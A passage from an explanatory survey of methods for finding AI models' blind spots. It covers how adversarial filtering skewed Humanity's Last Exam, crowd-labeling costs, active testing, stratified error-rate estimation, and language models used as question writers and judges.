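| Full set, Scale Labs leaderboard | 2026 | 54.8% |
| Full set with tools, Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 74.2% |
| HLE-Diamond, Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 | 68% |

The 74.2% is from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Tools probably account for part of the increase from 8%, but even without the 74.2%, the test went from nearly impossible to roughly half solved in less than two years.

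The original organizers made HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking company, replaced the full exam with this set in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*. In the company's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly answered 78% of the reasoning questions and 58% of the knowledge questions, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 78% and 50%. These models' remaining errors more often involve obscure facts than difficult reasoning.

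### Disputed answers

Some of the exam's official answers are wrong. In July 2025, FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI for science, estimated that about 30% of the answers to the chemistry and biology questions might be incorrect. The exam's team replicated part of this finding, according to Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam*.

One of FutureHouse's examples was a question about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element. Only a few atoms have ever existed, each for a fraction of a second, and chemists expect it to be solid at room temperature and not to behave like a noble gas. A model that answered "radon" would have been marked wrong, although many chemists would agree with it.

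FutureHouse blamed the contest's design. Contributors had to write questions that the models got wrong, which encouraged trick questions, and reviewers did not have to verify an answer fully if that would take more than five minutes. Verifying answers is difficult in any contest that goes beyond common knowledge. A crowd worker can see at a glance that a photograph shows a white dog, but a reviewer with a doctorate in chemistry may need a day in the library to check a claim outside their own branch of the subject.

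In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) systematically checked and revised the exam. Among the items they found problematic, the answer or explanation was flawed more often than the question itself, as we would expect if the filter was letting mistaken answers through.

The organizers have repeatedly revised the test in response. Besides HLE-Diamond, they maintain HLE-Rolling, which they update with corrections from outside experts. Scale Labs says researchers will need HLE-Rolling once models reach the "noise ceiling" of the original, the point at which most remaining errors are due to mistakes in the test.

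### Why the filter favors wrong answers

This kind of filter keeps questions with wrong official answers as well as hard ones, because it counts a model's correct answer as a failure when the official answer is wrong. Only about a fifth of submissions passed the exam's filter, but a question with a wrong official answer would pass nearly every time, so such questions make up a larger share of those that passed than of those submitted. The next section works through the numbers.

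The same effect can help find mistakes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested language models on 90 statistics questions from four exams, 73 of them multiple-choice. Before analyzing the results, the researchers rechecked every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. They found two wrong official answers, both in a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions. A contest that kept only the questions models failed would have kept both questions. Of the other questions with almost no correct answers, only the hard ones reveal a weakness in the models. The rest depended on an image or referred to another question that the models could not see.

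### Bias against the models in the filter

Keeping only the questions that one model gets wrong also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose models A and B each get 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, and 120 of those are the same questions. A contest that keeps only A's failures produces a test on which A scores 0% and B scores 40%, although the two are equally accurate on the original 1,000.

Using several models spreads this disadvantage among them but doesn't remove it. All the models in the filter start with scores close to zero, and they score above zero mainly because their answers vary between attempts and they can guess on multiple-choice questions. Scale AI announced that models had answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly, but much of that result followed from how the questions had been chosen. A new model can score a few points higher because it wasn't in the filter.

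In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used 18 language models, one at a time, to filter the easy examples out of existing test sets. Stronger models produced harder sets, but the ranking of the tested models depended heavily on which model had done the filtering. Filtering also kept a disproportionate number of examples on which human annotators had disagreed, so comparisons between models depended on the most disputed labels. In smaller experiments with examples that people had written to make a particular model fail, that model lost more accuracy than the others.

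This is good evidence that the bias is large enough to change a ranking. But the evidence comes from older models and language-understanding tasks, so the size of the bias in a contest like Humanity's Last Exam is uncertain.

The filter can also inflate calibration error, the typical gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. For the models tested at launch, Scale Labs reports accuracy below 10% and calibration errors above 80%, which it considers strong evidence that the models were making up answers. But even a perfectly calibrated model that gives 1,000 answers with 90% confidence gets 100 of them wrong. If a contest keeps only those 100 questions, the model's accuracy on them is zero and its calibration error is 90 percentage points. The high figures show that the exam contains many unknown unknowns for these models, but they don't show that the models were as overconfident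 on ordinary questions.

Comparisons between later models, which were not used to filter the questions, are more informative. Two models on the Scale Labs leaderboard both answer about 46% of the questions correctly, but one has a calibration error of 20 points and the other 51. Since both answered the same questions, the way the questions were chosen can hardly explain the difference.

### Exposing weaknesses or ranking models

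Defenders of these contests can reply that the sets are meant to expose weaknesses, not rank models. That is a fair answer for CATS4ML, because Aroyo and Paritosh wanted as many problematic examples as possible so that developers could find weak spots in their own models. A developer who learns that a classifier mistakes bats for birds can use that information regardless of how the photograph was chosen.

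The reply is less convincing once organizers publish a leaderboard. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* (Paritosh, 2021) already presents a benchmark based on the CATS4ML submissions. Scale Labs ranks models by their scores on Humanity's Last Exam and describes the test as a precise measurement of their capability. The reply also does not justify wrong official answers, since a question with a wrong answer exposes a weakness only in the test.

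On November 24, 2026, Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that a three-week public contest accompanies the exam, with $50,000 in prizes for people who find tasks that leading models still fail.

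In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) describe a much weaker filter than the one for Humanity's Last Exam. They gave each candidate prompt four times to each of five models and kept it if at least one of the 20 attempts was wrong. This avoids building a set that those models fail by design, but it also lets in prompts that a model got wrong once by chance. A prompt that the models get wrong 2% of the time has a 33% chance of passing the filter if the attempts are independent.

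They then selected prompts partly for "shock value", meaning that a failure had to look absurd for such a capable model. This makes the questions unrepresentative of easy questions in general, so the error rate is probably higher than in everyday use. The set is more useful for showing where and how often a model is inconsistent. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to answer all four versions of a prompt correctly on each of four attempts. Across all 18 models tested, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

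Removing only the questions that every model solves is a fairer way to make a test harder. Artificial Analysis started with 70 research-level physics questions from the CritPt benchmark and removed the 30 that seven leading models had each solved in all five attempts. This can't change how the seven rank, because each loses the same 30 correct answers. But any questions with wrong official answers would almost certainly be among the 40 that remain, so they would make up a larger share of the test.

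## What the search costs and what it can measure

Confident errors are usually rare, and the people who label inputs make mistakes. Suppose a search checks 10,000 inputs, the model gets 200 (2%) of them wrong, and a worker mislabels 5% of the inputs. The worker catches 190 of the 200 errors but also reports 490 of the 9,800 correct answers as errors. Only 190 of the 680 flagged cases, about 28%, are real errors.

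Similar arithmetic applies to Humanity's Last Exam, where 13,000 of more than 70,000 submitted questions passed the filter. If 5% of the submissions had a wrong official answer and all of those passed, they would make up about 27% of the 13,000.

### Checking the labels

The usual remedy is to ask three workers about every input and take the majority answer. If they make mistakes independently, the majority is wrong 0.7% of the time. It is cheaper to ask one worker about every input, then ask two more about only the inputs the first worker flagged.

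| Rule | Labels | Real errors flagged | False alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 10,000 | 190 | 490 | 28% |
| Majority of three for every input | 30,000 | 199 | 71 | 74% |
| Two more workers for flagged inputs only | 11,360 | 190 | 48 | 80% |

Rechecking only the flagged inputs leaves fewer false alarms than the full vote, because a false alarm can occur only if the first worker wrongly flags an input. In a full vote, two mistaken workers can also outvote a first worker who was right. But rechecking misses the ten real errors that the first worker approved, since nobody looks at those inputs again, while the full vote misses only one or two.

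The searcher can save money under both rules by asking the third worker only when the first two disagree, which reduces the full vote to about 20,950 labels and the recheck to about 11,155. At the 7.5 cents per website that Ipeirotis gave for a student intern, the full vote costs about $735 more than the recheck and finds nine more errors, or $81 for each. Whether an error is worth that much to find depends on the harm it could do, which could be a death or only a misplaced advertisement.

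These figures hold only if workers make mistakes independently. Suppose half of the 5% comes from inputs that every worker misreads the same way. A majority vote of three then raises the share of real errors only to about 42%, and more votes hardly help. The CATS4ML raters who disagreed about roast chickens and bird mascots faced inputs of this kind.

Labeling mistakes matter less where errors are common. In a group with a 30% error rate, about 89% of the cases that the same worker flags are real errors, so a bandit that finds such a group also gets more reliable reports from it. Groups with few errors are harder to tell apart, because a group with no errors appears to have an error rate of 5%, and a group with a true rate of 2% appears to have one of 6.8%. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest repeated labeling for noisy crowds but did not test it.

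Stored labels contain mistakes too. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) examined 45 film-review sentences for which a version of Llama 2 gave the official label a probability below 0.7%. Three-quarters of those labels were wrong. A search that relied on them would probably have counted all 45 sentences as unknown unknowns, although the model was right about most of them.

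### Retraining between rounds

Some searches need much more work from people than the number of selected inputs suggests. The iterative method of Han and colleagues is a good example. It looks for images that people and the model understand differently, adds them to the training data and repeats the process with the retrained model. Each round has five steps:

1. The model labels about 1,000 photographs.
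2. People describe each photograph. A program extracts the nouns, merges synonyms such as "airplane" and "aeroplane", and counts specific words such as "pigeon" partly towards general ones such as "bird".
3. For each photograph that the model labels with confidence of at least 0.65, the program ranks the others by similarity twice, once using the model's features and once using the descriptions.
4. It compares the top 100 photographs in the two rankings, giving the most weight to the highest places. The score runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical rankings.
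5. The 100 photographs with the lowest scores join the training set, with labels taken from the descriptions, and the model trains again.

For example, a model trained only on birds, zebras and trains labeled an airplane "bird" with a confidence of 0.999. The model's features might place the airplane among birds in flight, while the descriptions would place it among other airplanes. The two rankings would then have little in common, so the method would select the photograph.

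The experiment used COCO photographs of six kinds of object. The first training set contained birds, zebras and trains but no airplanes, giraffes or clocks, while the test photographs contained all six. Han and colleagues tried adding photographs of all six kinds and, separately, adding photographs of only the three missing kinds, which a searcher can do only after learning what is missing.

| Accuracy | Missing classes only | All six classes |
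|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Round 5 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Round 10 | (ended at round 9) | 0.82 |
| Last round | 0.85 (round 9) | 0.84 (round 19) |

The model's confidence in its errors on the missing classes also fell after one or two rounds of retraining. At the start, it averaged 0.785, compared with 0.678 for errors on the familiar classes. This drop turned some unknown unknowns into known unknowns, which an operator can send to a person for review even before the model learns the right answer.

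The improvement came with more errors on the familiar classes. In the first version, errors on birds, zebras and trains rose from 2.8% of all predictions in round 1 to 5.6% in round 9, or from about 6% to 11% of the photographs of those three classes.

### Counting the captions

The descriptions came from an existing set of COCO captions, with five per photograph. A new user would have to pay for them. With 1,000 photographs in a round, choosing 100 takes up to 5,000 captions. Reaching an accuracy of 0.83 in round 5 took four rounds of additions, or up to 20,000 captions for about 400 new training photographs. Fewer captions would be needed if some photographs appeared in more than one round.

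Asking people what each photograph shows would be much cheaper. One answer for each of the 1,000 photographs would reveal nearly all the errors in the round, and even three answers each would total 3,000, compared with 5,000 captions. People can usually name an object faster than they can write a sentence about it, and if they answer in their own words, they can also name a class that the model has never seen.

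Han and colleagues compared their method with the bandit and the coverage search by the number of photographs each selected. The version that used all six classes found more unknown unknowns than either of the others. But the two older methods need answers only for the photographs they select, while the new one needs captions for the whole test set. With 5,000 answers, the bandit could have checked every photograph in the round five times. Even without counting the captions, the coverage search improved the model more than the new method did, up to 500 selected photographs, because its choices covered the missing classes more evenly.

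The test was also easy in that errors were common. In the first round, 55 of the 100 photographs selected by the six-class version belonged to missing classes, but so did 51% of the whole test set, and the model misclassified every photograph from those classes. Random selection would have been a useful comparison. The method might have a larger advantage where errors are rare, but people would then have to describe many correctly classified photographs for each error found.

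### When to stop

Han and colleagues planned to stop once a missing class had about 300 training photographs, as many as each familiar class. Their results support stopping earlier. F1 scores for the missing classes reached about 0.8 with 100 photographs per class and rose little beyond 200. In the six-class version, the last nine rounds of additions raised accuracy by less than two percentage points and could have required 45,000 captions.

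A searcher needs a labeled test set to know when accuracy has leveled off and the search can stop. If the aim is to find errors rather than retrain a model, it may be more practical to stop when the next query costs more than it is likely to be worth. If a label costs 10 cents and finding an error is worth $5 to the searcher, the break-even point is an error rate of 2%. Lakkaraju and colleagues also propose setting the budget as a total cost instead of a number of queries, which would account for the extra time it takes to read longer texts.

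The searcher has to estimate that error rate from a sample, and a short run of correct answers doesn't show that the rate is very low. If 60 random queries in a group find no errors, the group's error rate could still be almost 5%, using a 95% upper confidence limit. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% at the same confidence level takes about 3,000 queries without an error. After 60 correct answers, a searcher has good reason to look for errors elsewhere, but hasn't shown that the group is safe.

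Checking the results repeatedly also makes confidence intervals less reliable. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for a sample size chosen in advance. If a searcher computes one at five equally spaced points during sampling, at least one of the five will miss the true value about 14% of the time. A searcher who stops as soon as the interval looks good may stop at one that misses the true value.

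A confidence sequence lets the searcher stop at any time. It gives an interval after every label, with a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true value, though they are wider than ordinary confidence intervals. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) chooses queries to narrow these intervals when estimating one model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark. *CELEUS* (2026) also allows continuous monitoring while an algorithm selects the test questions. Both methods can be used to decide when an accuracy estimate is precise enough, but not when a search has found every blind spot.

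### Live workers and stored answers

Many of the algorithms in this field have never been tested with crowd workers, who can be slow or wrong. Instead, their developers hid labels they already had and revealed each one when the algorithm queried it.

| Study | Source of the answers |
|---|---|
| Beat the Machine | Live players, with student interns as judges |
| Contradict the Machine | Live crowd workers |
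| Deblinder | Live crowd workers and AI practitioners |
| Scalpel-HS | Live crowd workers |
| AdaVision | Live participants |
| CATS4ML | Live contestants and raters |
| Lakkaraju and colleagues | Stored labels |
| Bansal and Weld | Stored labels |
| Maurer and Bennette | Stored labels |
| Han and colleagues | Stored captions and labels |

With stored answers, researchers can repeat an experiment many times. Maurer and Bennette's comparison of four search methods, for example, used 1.6 million answers. No research group would pay a crowd for that many, and it is much harder to separate a method's effect from luck in the live studies.

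Experiments with stored labels leave out parts of a live search, including the time a bandit algorithm spends waiting for each answer. If a crowd worker takes one minute to respond, 1,000 queries sent one at a time take nearly 17 hours, while 1,000 posted together may take only a few minutes. The experiments also assume that every answer is correct, so they can't show how often a false alarm would send the search to the wrong group.

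Live experiments can also show that workers' mistakes depend on the design of the task. In *Perspective*, Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues (2023) asked crowd workers to judge whether an image was unusual for its class. Their tool showed each image alongside visually similar images, typical members of the class and a random selection. The typical members help workers avoid calling an ordinary image unusual, and the similar images help them notice when an image looks more like another class. Workers were significantly faster and more accurate with the tool. A searcher can therefore partly control a mislabeling rate of 5%, but doing so takes more preparation.

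### Why the errors found do not give an error rate

Even when every label is correct, the error rate among the inputs a search selects doesn't measure how often the model fails overall. Suppose a collection has 9,000 ordinary inputs and 1,000 suspect ones. The searcher labels 50 random inputs from each group and finds one model error among the ordinary inputs and 20 among the suspect ones. The raw error rate is 21%, which overstates the rate for the whole collection because the suspect group supplied half the labeled inputs but makes up only a tenth of the collection.

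The correct estimate weights each group by its size:

0.9 × 1/50 + 0.1 × 20/50 = 0.018 + 0.040 = 5.8%

The raw rate is more than three and a half times too high. The weighted estimate is uncertain, mainly because of the ordinary inputs. One more error among them would raise it by 1.8 percentage points, while one more among the suspect inputs would raise it by only 0.2.

For this reason, the best way to allocate labels depends on whether the searcher wants to find errors or measure how often they occur. The table uses assumed true error rates of 2% and 40%.

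| How the searcher spends 100 labels | Errors found on average | Typical error of the estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| All on suspect inputs | 40 | No estimate for the whole collection |
| 50 on each group | 21 | 1.9 points |
| 72 ordinary, 28 suspect | 13 | 1.7 points |
| At random from the whole collection | 6 | 2.3 points |

The third row is close to the Neyman allocation, which gives each group labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its results. That row is the most precise of the four, but splitting the labels equally is almost as precise and finds more errors. A searcher can therefore find many errors and still measure precisely, provided that some labels go to inputs that nobody suspects.

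The approach in the first row finds the most errors but gives almost no information about the overall error rate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the range of error rates consistent with the labels alone. If 100 labeled suspect inputs include 40 errors and 60 correct answers, the error rate of the whole collection could be anywhere from 0.4% to 99.4%. Random sampling within the suspect group narrows the estimate for that group but not for the other 9,000 inputs.

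### Using confidence to form the groups

Answers can be grouped by the model's confidence, even if it is badly calibrated, because the estimate depends only on knowing each group's size and sampling at random within it. Grouping by confidence is useful if it separates answers with different error rates.

How the labels are divided among the groups matters more. Choi and colleagues tested this on thousands of multiple-choice questions, of which GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% correctly. With 200 labels, giving each confidence group the same number produced a typical error of 4.56 percentage points in the estimated accuracy. Dividing the labels in proportion to group size reduced this to 2.46 points, close to the 2.41 of the best possible division. A plain random sample of 200 would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points, so equal division was worse than using no groups. It put too many labels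 in small groups and too few in the large ones that determine the average.

Labeling mistakes also affect the estimate, but a searcher can correct for them if the workers' mislabeling rate is known. In the example at the start of this section, a single worker would flag 6.8% of the inputs. With a mislabeling rate of 5%, the true error rate is

(0.068 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 2%

This calculation gives the right rate even though nobody knows which of the flagged cases are real, but the result is sensitive to the assumed rate of worker mistakes. If the searcher assumes that workers mislabel 6%, the calculation gives 0.9%. Someone has to check a sample of the workers' answers to estimate their mistake rate well enough.

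Choi and colleagues apply the same correction when one language model judges another's answers. The correction requires people to label some answers to measure how often the judge accepts right and wrong ones. This needed fewer human labels than checking a random sample directly in only six of 56 pairings of judge and model, and in none of the 56 on questions with images. Many judges accepted too many wrong answers, so the correction magnified the uncertainty.

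### Searches that adapt as they go

In the example with two groups, the searcher fixed the number of labels in advance. A bandit decides where to query next after each answer, and this can bias even the error rate it reports for a single group. Suppose a large group has an error rate of 30%, and the searcher queries it a second time only if the first query finds an error. In 70% of searches, the first answer is correct and the observed rate is zero. In the other 30%, the observed rate averages 65%, because the first query found an error and the second has a 30% chance of finding another. The average over all searches is 0.3 × 65% = 19.5%, well below the true 30%.

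The search keeps querying groups that start well, which corrects their high estimates, but it leaves the low estimates of groups that start badly uncorrected. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) warn in *Pro-Active Inference* that simply averaging answers collected this way can give a biased result. Their method combines the labels so far with a model's predictions for the remaining inputs, then uses each new label to correct for errors in those predictions. The correction is larger when the input was less likely to be selected.

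This is a form of importance weighting, which counts each label in inverse proportion to the chance of selecting that input. In the example, each of the 9,000 ordinary inputs had a 50 in 9,000 chance of selection, so its label counts as 180 inputs. Each of the 1,000 suspect inputs had a 50 in 1,000 chance, so its label counts as 20. With one error found among the ordinary inputs and 20 among the suspect ones, the estimated total is 1 × 180 + 20 × 20 = 580 errors, again 5.8% of 10,000.

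Importance weighting works only if every input has a known chance of selection above zero. The Bandit for Unknown Unknowns does not meet this condition, because it always queries the group with the highest index and gives the others no chance at that step. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) meets it by mixing a small amount of uniform random selection into its selection rule.

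The weighted estimate is right on average, but the weights can make it far off in any one search. Suppose a search makes 90% of its draws from suspect inputs and 10% at random from the whole collection. An input outside the suspect group is then a tenth as likely to be drawn as it would be in a plain random sample, so its label counts ten times. In a search with 100 labels, a single error on such an input adds ten percentage points to the estimated error rate.

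### Active testing

Researchers have developed these ideas mainly to measure models with fewer labels. In 2010, Sawade, Landwehr and colleagues proposed active risk estimation. "Risk" is a model's average loss, which equals its error rate if each wrong answer counts as 1 and each right answer as 0. Their method used importance weighting but could draw the same input more than once, which wastes information when the collection is limited.

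Active testing, which Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, introduced, draws each input at most once and can adapt its choices as labels arrive. A second model, called the surrogate, predicts the true labels. Inputs on which the model under test is likely to have a high loss get a greater chance of selection. The label from draw *m* then has the weight

1 + [(*N* − *M*)/(*N* − *m*)] × [1/((*N* − *m* + 1)*q*) − 1]

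Here *N* is the number of inputs, *M* is the budget and *q* is the probability of selecting that input on draw *m*. If all the remaining inputs were equally likely, the weight is 1. On the first of 100 draws from 10,000 inputs, an input four times as likely to be selected as under uniform random selection gets a weight of 0.26, and one a tenth as likely gets 9.9.

The estimate is more precise than one from random sampling if the surrogate predicts errors well, but less precise if it predicts them poorly, because an error that the surrogate rated unlikely gets a large weight. This is a particular danger with unknown unknowns if the surrogate shares the blind spots of the model under test.

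### Results for language models

Berrada and colleagues reduced the computation needed for active testing enough to make it practical for language models. They gave the surrogate a few labeled examples in its prompt and never updated it. They tested versions of Llama 2 on four kinds of text classification, with up to 400 labels. In the median case, the estimation error was 32% lower than with random sampling. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, worked well even for a target with 70 billion.

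The clearest failure came from the mislabeled film-review sentences described earlier. The larger model gave their official labels very low probabilities, so these sentences had a large effect on the estimated loss. The problem disappeared when Berrada and colleagues removed the sentences with the highest losses. Evaluating a model through its most surprising errors therefore has the same weakness as searching for them, because wrong labels can look like surprising model errors in both cases.

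Results from 2026 are less favorable to weighting individual inputs. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues found that random sampling beat standard active testing on two image collections, probably because the surrogate predicted the losses poorly. Their method uses another model's predictions to account for part of the loss and estimates only the remainder from the selected labels. It beat random sampling in all but one of their tests, where the two performed about the same.

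*Generative Active Testing* (Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues, 2026) reports an even clearer case. On a set of medical questions, the weighted estimate had an error of 0.00531, while a plain average of the same kind of selected answers had an error of 0.00166. The plain average is biased in theory, but here the bias did less harm than the unstable weights. That may not hold for a search that targets errors, as the 21% in the earlier example shows.

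For language models that write out their answers, *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that weighting each input individually did no better than random sampling on any of four benchmarks. The paper's method instead has a smaller model answer every question ten times and groups the questions by how much those answers vary. It then samples at random within each group and weights the results by group size, as in the example with 9,000 ordinary inputs. This matched the precision of random sampling with 15% to 28% fewer labels (22.9% fewer on average).

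More adaptation does not always help. In tests on eight datasets, Wu and colleagues' method usually beat an earlier adaptive one, but simpler methods, including random sampling, were sometimes more precise. For someone who needs an error rate and has little time to tune a method, random samples from a few large groups are probably the safest choice. The savings reported for language models are useful when experts must do the labeling, but they are small compared with the gains a directed search can make in finding errors.

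### Inputs with no sampling probability

None of these corrections works for an input that someone invented. A worker who writes "The best thing about this comedy is that it ends" has not drawn the sentence from a collection, so nobody can say how likely it was to appear or what weight to give it. The same is true of most contest entries and of the pages submitted in Beat the Machine, which already existed on the web but were chosen by players for their own reasons. No adjustment can therefore turn the players' 27% success rate into an error rate for the web.

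An invented input can still suggest a group to sample. Suppose the sarcastic sentence leads a searcher to look for reviews that contain "best", and 3,000 of the 100,000 stored reviews contain it. The searcher labels 100 of the 3,000 at random and finds four confident errors. Confident errors in this group then make up about 4% of the group, or about 0.12% of the collection.

The result describes the stored reviews. It also applies to future reviews if the stored ones are a random sample of what the model will receive, though with some extra uncertainty from sampling. If reviewers start writing differently, the searcher needs new reviews and labels.

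## Language models as the searchers

In every search described so far, people find or invent inputs, explain why a model fails on them, or supply the right answers. A language model can do all three jobs for much less money, but it may have the same gaps in its knowledge as the model it is testing.

### People and a language model compared

*Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* compares how well people and a language model explain errors and write new inputs. Lippmann, Spaan and Yang trained text classifiers for three tasks: deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, whether a film review is positive, and whether a sentence answers a question.

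To get a supply of errors, they attacked the classifiers with two programs, one that swaps words for near-synonyms and one that changes letters. The confidence threshold was again 0.65. A person or GPT-3.5 Turbo then did three things with these errors:

- explain an error in a way that would cover similar ones (if a classifier calls a message positive once "sad" becomes "dejected", it may be weak on less common words)
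- guess at a different cause, which might produce errors that nobody has found
- write new training examples, with labels, to fit both explanations

These examples enlarged the training data by 2%. The researchers retrained the classifiers, attacked them again and counted the confident errors. The table shows the average drop in the count across two classifiers and both kinds of attack.

| Task | Examples from people | Examples from the model |
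|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 43.7% | 27.7% |
| Film reviews | 18.7% | 23.8% |
| Questions and answers | 2.6% | 18.8% |
| Average | 21.7% | 23.4% |

(The paper's introduction gives averages of 15.8% and 22.4%, which don't match its detailed results.) Adding known errors with their correct labels to the training data reduced the count by only 8%.

The human results varied much more. Several participants misunderstood the question-and-answer task, and in one test their examples increased the number of confident errors by 5%. In another test, human examples cut the number from 952 to 418, and without that result the human average would be 18.6%. People sometimes noticed things the model missed, for example that changing "June 15" to "John 15" turns a date into a Bible reference. Lippmann and colleagues write that people tended to do better on both of the more familiar tasks, but according to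 their figures the model did better on film reviews.

The 168 participants cost $1,072, while the model produced the same number of explanations and examples for $46. Their averages were similar, so the model is clearly the better value for this job. The main comparison has no group of synthetic examples written without explanations, so it is less clear how much the explanations contributed. The errors also came from deliberate alterations, so the experiment mostly measures resistance to odd synonyms and misspellings.

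The classifiers, BERT (2018) and Llama 2 (2023), are old by now, and GPT-3.5 Turbo is several generations behind current models. A newer model would probably write better examples, which would strengthen the case for using one.

### Following errors through Wikipedia

A language model can also write the questions for a search that runs without people. Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, looked for facts that models get wrong among the 28.8 million paragraphs of English Wikipedia. Their method, stochastic error ascent, uses each failure to decide where to look next:

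1. The program draws 40 paragraphs from 13 broad categories.
2. GPT-4o writes four-choice questions about each paragraph and rewords them, making 25 questions per paragraph.
3. The model under test answers without seeing the paragraph. If it gets more than half the questions wrong, the paragraph becomes a lead, and the program removes it from the collection so that the search can't return to it.
4. For each lead, the program finds the 50 most similar paragraphs, looking first for similar articles and then within them. It draws the next 40 paragraphs at random from these.
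5. The program records which leads produced later failures and drops a lead if the failures that followed from it have an average error rate below 0.5.

The cycle repeats until the budget runs out. As printed, the last step can only drop leads that produced no further failures, because a paragraph counts as a failure only if its error rate is above 0.5.

Unlike a bandit algorithm, this search does not reward exploring neglected areas. It relies on errors clustering by topic, which they evidently do, since the overall error rate barely rose during the search when Song and colleagues replaced the similar paragraphs with random ones.

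Stochastic error ascent found 26.7% more errors than AutoBencher, which also builds difficult tests from Wikipedia. Eight models answered 2,000 questions from each method, and on average they got 38% of the stochastic error ascent questions wrong, compared with 30% of the AutoBencher questions. The reported cost per error was one-ninth as high for stochastic error ascent.

The paper claims that the method found 40.7 times as many errors as Automated Capability Discovery, at 1/599 of the cost per error. This comparison is weak evidence about which search is better, because it counts failed paragraphs for the method but failed tasks for the baseline, which has a language model invent whole tasks.

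A full run of 20,000 questions cost $29 to $77, depending on the model tested. At an error rate of 38%, each wrong answer costs 0.4 to 1 cent. Each separate fact the model gets wrong costs more, because many of the questions are rewordings, but the price is still far below the roughly 80 cents per error in the 2011 game.

### Growing a tree of questions

A search that only follows earlier errors may stay in one area. *ProbeLLM* divides its effort between new topics and variations on known failures. It arranges test questions in two trees, one for each kind of search, and starts both from benchmark questions that the model has already failed. Each round has five steps:

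1. An upper-confidence-bound rule, like those described earlier for groups, chooses between the broad and the close search.
2. The same rule moves down the chosen tree, favoring questions whose offspring have often caused failures or that it has seldom tried. It stops at a question that has room for another offspring.
3. A language model writes a new question. In the broad search, it sees representative questions from the topics covered so far and has to choose a different topic. In the close search, it changes a detail of the selected question, such as a name.
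4. The same language model works out a reference answer, using web search or Python code where needed. The model under test answers the question, and a judge compares the two answers.
5. The program adds the result to the record of every question on the path through the tree.

Suppose the broad search has produced 8 failures in 20 tries and the close search 18 in 40. With the exploration bonus at half strength, the broad search scores 0.40 + 0.23 = 0.63 and the close search scores 0.45 + 0.16 = 0.61, so the broad search goes next despite its lower failure rate.

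The language model may make this choice poorly. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, used little of its budget to explore before it settled on an option. In a search through a tree, it stayed on the branch it picked first.

The rule makes more sense for the close search than for the broad one. A model may well fail variations on a question it has already failed, but the broad search writes questions unlike the earlier ones, so a question's record is little help in predicting whether the model will fail the next question generated from it. *ProbeLLM* reports no test without the rule, so the rule's contribution is unknown. The split of effort between the two kinds of search had no consistent relation to the error rate.

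With 100 questions per benchmark, the search produced error rates between 31% and 90% across 12 models and five benchmarks. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average error rate was 80%, compared with 50% for AutoDetect (an earlier search for weaknesses) and 41% for PAIR. PAIR is a weak baseline because it was designed to get around a model's safety training. Each question cost less than 10 cents on average, so at a 50% error rate, finding a failure costs less than 20 cents.

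The average error rate fell with newer models, from 75% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 29% for GPT-5.2, and the number of failure clusters fell from 16 to 5. GPT-5.2's clusters were also more specialized, and one concerned a detail of a spectroscopy technique.

To describe each cluster, the program also gives a language model a few typical failures, along with failures from the edge of the cluster, each paired with the most similar question that the model under test got right. The correct answers should help prevent descriptions that are too broad, which was the problem in the zebra example. Five annotators gave the descriptions average scores of 4.3 to 4.5 out of 5 for accuracy, detail and usefulness. But the annotators compared the descriptions only with failures from the same cluster, not with new inputs.

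Between 32% and 51% of the failures in five of the models belonged to no cluster. Some may be isolated mistakes, and others may belong to blind spots that the search sampled too thinly to reveal.

Neither of these searches sets a confidence threshold, so both mix known and unknown unknowns. Many of the errors may well be confident. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested models on questions that depend on a definition they have not seen. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, disagreement among ten answers to the same question ranked a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

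### When the judge makes the same mistakes

Judging is the riskiest of the three jobs to give a language model, because a judge with the same blind spot as the model being tested will approve the errors that fall there. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of four-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

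Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a judge model that grades by its own answers gets 100 wrong, including 80 of the same ones. If the two give the same wrong answer on 60% of those 80, the judge approves 48 errors. It also rejects 20 correct answers on the questions that only it gets wrong. The search then reports 172 errors, of which 152 are real. The total looks reasonable even though it omits the 48 errors that both models make, and asking the same judge again won't reveal them.

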